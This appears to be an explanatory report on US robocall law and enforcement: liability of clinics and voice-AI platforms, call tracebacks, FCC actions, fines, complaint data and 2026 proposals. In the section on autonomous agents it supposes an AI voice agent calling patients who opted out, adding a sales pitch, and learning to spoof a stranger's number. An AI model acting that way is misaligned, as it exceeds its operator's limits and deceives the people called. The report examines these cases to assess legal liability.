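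The defendants replied that only 246 of the people in Arizona who got the warranty calls had complained, a tiny share of 55 million. The judge was not persuaded, and in May 2024 she refused to dismiss the case. A low number of complaints is weak evidence, since most people who get an illegal call just hang up.

Reeves also argued that she could not be liable because she was an independent contractor. The judge answered that the matter depends on facts such as who had the right to control the work, and that calling someone a contractor or paying them like one does not settle it. The states say Reeves managed customers' settings and chose which provider would receive one customer's traffic. An employee of a voice-AI platform who keeps a suspicious account running could face a similar argument.

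The attorneys general can sue under the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which forbids giving a telemarketer substantial help while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rule. A state doesn't have to prove that the provider initiated any calls. Private individuals can sue under the rule only if they have lost more than $50,000, which excludes most patients.

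A few reminder calls that look lawful should create little risk for the clinic's own provider. The risk rises if the provider receives specific warnings about a customer and keeps serving that customer as before.

### What if the agent chooses whom to call?

In both *Saunders* and the New Hampshire case, people chose the numbers, the timing and the message. A voice agent may make some of those choices itself. Suppose the clinic tells its agent to fill Friday's empty slots, and the agent finds an old patient list and calls people on it who had asked the clinic to stop calling. No court appears to have decided who initiated a call like that.

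The clinic would probably still be liable. It started the software, gave it the goal and the list, and stood to gain from the bookings. The law of agency treats software as a tool, so the clinic could not blame the AI agent as it might blame a contractor who ignored its instructions. The same reasoning applies when the agent chooses its own words, for example by adding a teeth-whitening offer that turns a reminder into telemarketing.

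VoApps looked passive because its customer had made every decision. A platform is in a worse position, however, if it sells an agent that finds prospects, chooses when to call and writes the pitch, because those same factors begin to count against it. The platform could answer that the clinic switched the feature on. That reply is reasonable if the clinic set clear limits, but weaker if the platform advertised an agent that needs none.

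An agent's autonomy matters most where the law requires a guilty state of mind, as it does for triple damages under the TCPA and for the ban on spoofing. Kramer made his intent easy to prove by telling investigators that using Sullivan's number was "a deliberate move by me". If an agent learned by itself to show a particular stranger's number because more people answered, the FCC might struggle to prove that any person intended to deceive. The FCC would have a better case if someone at the clinic had seen the pattern in the call records and let it continue.

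### What can a contract shift?

The clinic and the platform can agree by contract on which of them ultimately pays, typically through an indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses from a lawsuit. But the patient never signed the contract and can still sue whichever company the law makes liable. The contract doesn't bind the FCC either.

An indemnity is also worth only as much as the customer can pay. The damages for thousands of unlawful calls would bankrupt most dental clinics, so a platform that relied on a customer like Kramer to cover its losses would probably get nothing.

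A contract's description of the platform can count against the customer. Dyck-O'Neal's agreement described VoApps as a "passive conduit for the distribution of content and information", and the judge treated this as a sign that Dyck-O'Neal was in control. TCPAWorld advises platforms to present themselves as conduits, but that won't help a platform that edits messages or chooses whom to call. A customer that wants the platform to count as the caller needs a contract that clearly says so, and even that is unlikely to work if the customer supplies the call list and detailed instructions.

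A contract is more useful if it says who checks consent before each call, who keeps the opt-out list, and who must stop a campaign when complaints arrive. If the platform is responsible for the list and loses a patient's request to stop, and the agent calls again, the patient can still recover damages from the clinic, but the clinic has a straightforward claim against the platform for the money.

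## Does enforcement reach the people behind illegal calls?

Enforcement reaches the telephone companies that carry illegal calls more often than it reaches the callers. If providers cooperate, investigators can trace a call to its source within days. Cutting off a provider that keeps sending illegal traffic takes months, and collecting money from a caller is even harder. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), in 2024 the agency imposed one fine under the law on robocalls and spoofing, and neither it nor the Justice Department collected any money under that law.

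### Tracing one call

Suppose a patient gets a call that shows their dental clinic's number, and a synthetic voice asks for a card number to hold an appointment. If the patient complains to the FTC, probably nobody will investigate that one call. People sent the FTC over 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in its 2025 fiscal year. The Industry Traceback Group (2025), led by the trade association USTelecom and registered by the FCC to trace suspicious calls, carried out 5,014 US tracebacks in 2024. A single complaint mainly helps to show that many people are getting similar calls.

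The group traces sample calls, which together represent millions or billions of others. Law-enforcement agencies requested more than 800 of its 2024 tracebacks. Other requests come from companies such as YouMail, whose users flag suspicious voicemails, or from organisations that scammers impersonate. The clinic could therefore request a traceback itself, though it might have to pay a fee.

The traceback starts at the patient's end:

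1. The group sends details of the call to the patient's mobile network.
2. The network looks up which company handed it the call and enters the answer in an online portal.
3. That company names the provider before it, and so on along the route.
4. The traceback ends at the originating provider, which should know its customer, or at a company that can't or won't answer.

Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each provider on a call's route. Since January 2024, FCC rules have given each provider 24 hours to respond to a traceback request. The average traceback that year had 4.9 hops between providers, so it would take about five days if every provider used its full 24 hours.

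| Industry Traceback Group figures | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected illegal robocalls traced | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Live scam calls traced | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average hops per traceback | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Providers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed tracebacks in which the caller got a warning or lost service | 84% | 69% |

The last row is the group's closest measure of whether tracebacks affect callers, and the figure worsened. It combines callers who were warned with callers who lost service, though a caller who is only warned can keep calling. Even a caller who loses service can open an account with another provider.

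Some tracebacks stall because a provider says it can't find the call in its records, which the group describes as an emerging tactic. Others lead to an impostor that has copied a real telephone company's name or registered a similar web address. In about 7% of completed tracebacks in 2024, the provider said someone had broken into its customer's account or system. If a thief stole the clinic's login for its telephone provider, a traceback could end at the clinic.

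The group also traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes, which are devices that place calls through many SIM cards. Police still have to find the boxes, so the group's members share data with one another to help.

The FCC says that a disproportionate number of illegal calls start with internet telephone providers. This is the agency's impression from its investigations, because the group doesn't record which originating providers are internet companies. Callers also route traffic through foreign internet providers, which makes tracebacks harder for American authorities.

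### Warning a provider and cutting it off

Once a traceback identifies a provider, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau can send it a notice describing the suspicious calls. The provider must promptly investigate, then either stop the calls or explain why they are legal. If it does neither, the bureau can issue an initial order giving it a last chance to comply. The bureau can then issue a final order requiring the companies that take calls directly from the provider to stop doing so 30 days later.

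Enforcement can be slow, as the case of Veriwave Telco shows. The bureau sent Veriwave a notice on 4 April 2024 about recorded calls promoting a "National Tax Relief Program". The calls had increased during the three months before the tax filing season opened on 29 January. Veriwave didn't reply, and the initial order came on 8 July, after most people had filed their taxes. The FCC's account of 2024 describes five notices and this one initial order, but no final order.

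The FCC can also remove a provider from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Other providers must then stop accepting calls directly from it. Joshua Bercu, who runs the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress that the power to remove or block providers "gives real teeth to the regime" (Bercu (2025)).

The largest use of this power began in December 2024, when the FCC ordered 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. In August 2025, it removed more than 1,200 of them, according to NTD's *FCC Disconnects 1,200 Voice Service Providers in Robocall Crackdown*. The removed providers need approval from two FCC bureaus to return. The FCC removed them for deficient filings, so the total doesn't show how many had carried illegal calls.

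A smaller state campaign focused more closely on robocalls. A task force of 51 attorneys general wrote to dozens of providers that it believed were neglecting their duties, and to 99 companies that accepted calls from such providers. Thirteen companies lost their place in the database, according to National Law Review's *Don't Leave Your Robocall Obligations Behind in 2026!* (2026). In December 2025, the task force also asked four larger companies, including Lumen and Bandwidth, how they would address its concerns. Pressing larger companies is sensible because one that refuses bad traffic can cut off many small sources at once.

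Removing a provider is less effective if its owners can start again under another name. Tracebacks in 2024 identified 275 providers that had not come up before, about as many as in 2023. The FCC describes some internet providers as having little more than a few staff, rented servers and a virtual office.

Calling is also cheap. Calling a US mobile costs less than a cent a minute wholesale, and some providers bill in six-second increments. At one cent a minute, a million six-second calls would cost $1,000. Being dropped by a provider therefore does little harm to a caller if the next one accepts the business.

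### Fines that nobody pays

Before the FCC fines a caller, it issues a notice proposing the amount and gives the caller a chance to respond. If the caller doesn't pay the final fine, the agency refers the case to the Justice Department.

In the New Hampshire case, the FCC sent its notice to Lingo 16 days after the fake Biden calls. It proposed Kramer's fine after four months, imposed it after eight and referred the unpaid debt after ten. That was relatively fast. The FCC fined Kenneth Moser, who ran Marketing Support Systems, in 2020 but didn't refer the fine until March 2023.

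The FCC lists ten such referrals between August 2018 and December 2024. Several cover groups of people and companies, and one group included firms with Panama in their names. A fine on such a company may be worth little if its owners have moved the money or live abroad.

A 2019 law removed one cause of delay by letting the FCC propose a fine without first formally warning the robocaller. It also gave the FCC four years to act against spoofing or intentional robocall violations. These changes help the FCC impose fines, but they don't make the fines easier to collect.

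The FTC has recovered more, partly because many of its targets are businesses with money. National Law Review reports that the FTC's 151 Do Not Call and robocall cases had produced more than $178 million in civil penalties and $112 million in refunds and surrendered profits by January 2026. Orrick (2026) puts the total collected from violators since the Do Not Call Registry began at nearly $400 million. The two totals presumably count different payments.

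### Private lawsuits reach different people

The patient who got the fake clinic call could in theory sue the caller under the TCPA for at least $500. But the only number she has belongs to the clinic, which did nothing wrong. To identify the caller, she would need the provider's records, which may lead to a false name or another country.

A private lawsuit works much better against the real clinic. If the clinic's agent calls patients without consent, the patients know the clinic's name and address, and it probably has insurance or other assets. A criminal gang may never receive a court summons even if it makes 10 million illegal calls, but a business that carelessly makes 10,000 could face $5 million in damages.

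Despite this imbalance, private suits give businesses a strong reason to check consent and honour requests to stop, and they let victims act without waiting for an overworked agency. But they mostly deter companies that expect to be found, so a rise in TCPA lawsuits would be weak evidence that fraudsters were making fewer calls.

Public authorities have an advantage against hidden callers because they can demand records from every provider on the route and cut off service without having to collect any money. The Industry Traceback Group received 330 subpoenas and other investigative demands in 2024, up from 198 in 2023. Public enforcement seems most promising against American providers that knowingly carry illegal calls, as the states accuse Avid Telecom of doing. These providers can lose customers and their database listing even if the callers are out of reach.

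### Are illegal calls becoming less common?

Complaints have fallen since 2021, but not steadily. The table shows complaints to the FCC by the part of the law they concern.

| Year | Artificial or recorded voices, autodialling and junk faxes | Do Not Call violations | Illegal spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38,657 | 92,043 | 53,763 |
| 2021 | 46,189 | 97,677 | 57,075 |
| 2022 | 39,436 | 70,753 | 39,744 |
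| 2023 | 31,042 | 57,917 | 31,594 |
| 2024 | 33,137 | 73,028 | 29,180 |

One complaint can appear in several columns, so adding the columns would overstate the total. Spoofing complaints fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024. That could mean less spoofing, but people usually can't tell whether a number is false, and some fraudsters have switched to numbers they rent.

The FTC receives far more complaints. They rose in fiscal 2025 but were still about half the 2021 level, according to Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Robocall complaints were also well below their 2017 peak. The FTC attributes the decline to its cases against internet telephone providers and companies that supply calling software. Enforcement may well have helped, but call-blocking apps could also have reduced complaints, and some people may have given up complaining.

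The official figures are also slow to appear. The FCC's December 2025 report covers enforcement in 2024. Commsrisk found that the December 2024 report covered 2023, although the previous year's report had already covered that year up to November.

The best evidence that enforcement can stop a large campaign comes from 2022. Car-warranty robocalls fell from an estimated peak of more than a billion a month to almost none after the FCC and the states acted, according to USTelecom (2023). USTelecom was promoting the traceback programme it runs, and the estimate comes from Robokiller, which makes a call-blocking app. Still, measurement error is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

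Fewer robocalls may not mean less fraud. Total volume includes lawful calls such as clinic reminders, and a recording that everyone ignores adds as much to it as a call that costs someone their savings. If scammers replaced a million recordings with a thousand well-researched conversations, volume would fall sharply, but losses might rise.

There are signs of a move in that direction. The Industry Traceback Group more than doubled its traces of live, targeted scam calls in 2024. It chose to look for more of these calls because it thought they were doing more harm, so the increase doesn't measure how common they are. A better measure of fraud would combine the money lost with the number of victims and allow for victims who never report it.

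None of these official counts lists AI-voice calls separately. The FCC counts them with ordinary recordings, autodialled calls and junk faxes. The FTC separates robocalls from live telemarketing, but people reporting a call have to judge which they heard. Someone fooled by a conversational agent would probably report a live caller. As agents improve, the figures could therefore show fewer robocalls and more live calls even if machines were making more of the calls. The FCC warns of AI robocalls that imitate real conversations but doesn't estimate how many there are.

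Adding a box for suspected AI voices to the complaint form would have the same weakness. Traceback would be a better way to count AI calls, because the originating provider could ask its customer what software placed the call. Even a small random sample of traced calls, checked against the customers' records, would be more useful than thousands of guesses from people filing complaints.

### What providers must check now, and what the FCC wants to add

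Much of the FCC's work in 2026 has aimed to stop bad callers before they place a call. The table separates rules in force from the agency's proposals.

| Subject | Rule in force | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | Internet telephone providers with direct access to numbers must make robocall certifications | March: extend certification and disclosure to every provider that receives numbers, including from another company |
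| Customers | Originating providers must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls | April: require providers to obtain, verify, keep and recheck information about customers, with penalties for each illegal call |
| Upstream providers | Providers must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that companies sending them calls aren't using them to carry a high volume of illegal traffic | May: set minimum checks and monitoring, and require providers to refuse likely sources of illegal calls |
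| Signing rights | STI-GA's policies determine who gets and keeps a token | May: require STI-GA to vet providers and investigate misuse |
| Robocall Mitigation Database | All providers must file, and others may accept calls only from those listed | July: require better information, make removal easier and keep removed providers from returning |

The current rule requires providers to know their customers but doesn't list the documents they must collect. A small local company can therefore rely on personal knowledge, but a careless provider can also claim that an email address and a credit card were enough. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, said some providers "do the bare minimum (or worse)".

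Stricter customer checks would probably help most with tracebacks, because investigators have a real person to look for if the provider has verified who opened the account. The checks would help less when a fraudster uses stolen identity documents or breaks into an honest customer's account. To catch those cases, a provider has to watch for sudden changes in calling patterns, such as a clinic that normally makes forty calls a day placing forty thousand overnight.

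The May proposal would apply similar checks between telephone companies. A provider would have to collect detailed information directly from each company that sends it calls, check that it is genuine, and find out whether the company complies with certain FCC rules. The provider could also compare the information with the database. This should catch some of the impostors that the Industry Traceback Group describes, because a fake company that copies a real one's name may not be able to match all its other details.

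A dishonest provider would be responsible for checking its own dishonest customers. The FCC's answer is to have the next company on the route check that provider too. This works only if at least one honest company looks closely enough, and companies that earn money from the traffic have a reason not to look closely. The proposed oversight of signing rights would add an outside check, though STI-GA disputes that the FCC can require it.

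The Robocall Mitigation Database contains more than 11,000 filings. In its July notice, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the FCC proposes making it harder for bad providers to enter the database and easier to remove them, and discusses audits. In November, 49 attorneys general sent the FCC suggestions for strengthening the database, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

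The notice could matter a great deal to voice-AI platforms. The FCC worries that some companies provide telephone service without realising that they count as providers. It says a company's status doesn't depend on what it calls its service or whether it deals directly with the people using it. The agency also says it is clarifying who counts as a provider today, not adding new companies. A platform that resells calling to clinics may therefore already need a database filing, so it has reason to check before the final rules are issued.

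### What the checks would cost small providers

A small provider can reasonably object that checks cost it more per call. A national carrier can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions of calls, while a rural company with three employees may have to take someone away from repairing lines. The Voice on the Net Coalition, the trade group for internet calling companies, prefers voluntary best practices for checking upstream providers.

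Small providers also face penalties for errors in their database filings. Under rules the FCC published in January 2026, the base fine is $10,000 for each false or inaccurate entry and $1,000 for each failure to update an entry within ten business days of a change. Those fines are trivial for a large carrier but could hurt a small company that forgot to report a new address.

Supporters of stricter checks reply that lax ones harm everyone else. The FCC suggests that new internet providers are multiplying because they are so easy to set up, and if small ones were exempt, scammers would know what kind of company to create. The attorneys general oppose voluntary standards because the worst providers would be the least likely to adopt them.

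Both sides have reasonable arguments, and how much checking a provider must do could depend on its traffic instead of its size. Every provider could verify its customers' identities, while only those carrying large numbers of very short calls would need costly continuous monitoring. A rural company serving farms and a dental clinic would then have little extra to do.

If penalties are charged per call, a provider that let through a million illegal calls could owe more than it would ever earn. A company with rented servers and no savings could close rather than pay, so large fines would mainly influence established providers. For the others, removing them quickly and banning their owners from returning would probably matter more.

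### The vote on Chinese companies' access to numbers

On 19 November 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, among others, from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). The decision also restricts internet telephone providers that use equipment from companies such as Huawei and ZTE (KFBK News Radio, *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access*, 2026). The FCC has adopted these restrictions, unlike the proposals on vetting. It is still considering whether to revoke existing rights to numbers and ban such companies from operating data centres in the United States.

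The vote continues a long effort to remove Chinese state-owned carriers from American networks. Between 2019 and 2022, the FCC denied or revoked several companies' rights to provide telephone service. *FCC First* (Rupy, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the agency ordered three Chinese carriers to justify staying in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the first time it had cited national security as a reason for removal.

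Carr said the November decision strengthens the "first line of defense" against illegal robocallers. The decision may help national security, but its effect on robocalls will probably be modest if American banks are right that most illegal calls start inside the United States. The ban also covers only direct access to numbers, so a caller could still try to get them from an American reseller. The FCC's March proposal, which covers providers that get numbers indirectly, targets that route more closely.

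The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists four robocall bills before Congress. One would require callers to disclose when AI is imitating a human and would raise some fines, but higher fines would achieve little against callers who already don't pay. Another bill, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, would create a task force on unlawful robocalls, and a revised version reached the full Senate on 1 June 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The task force couldn't arrest anyone abroad, but it could help if it persuaded foreign regulators to make their providers answer traceback requests. The Industry Traceback Group is already working with groups in other countries on a system that could trace calls across borders.
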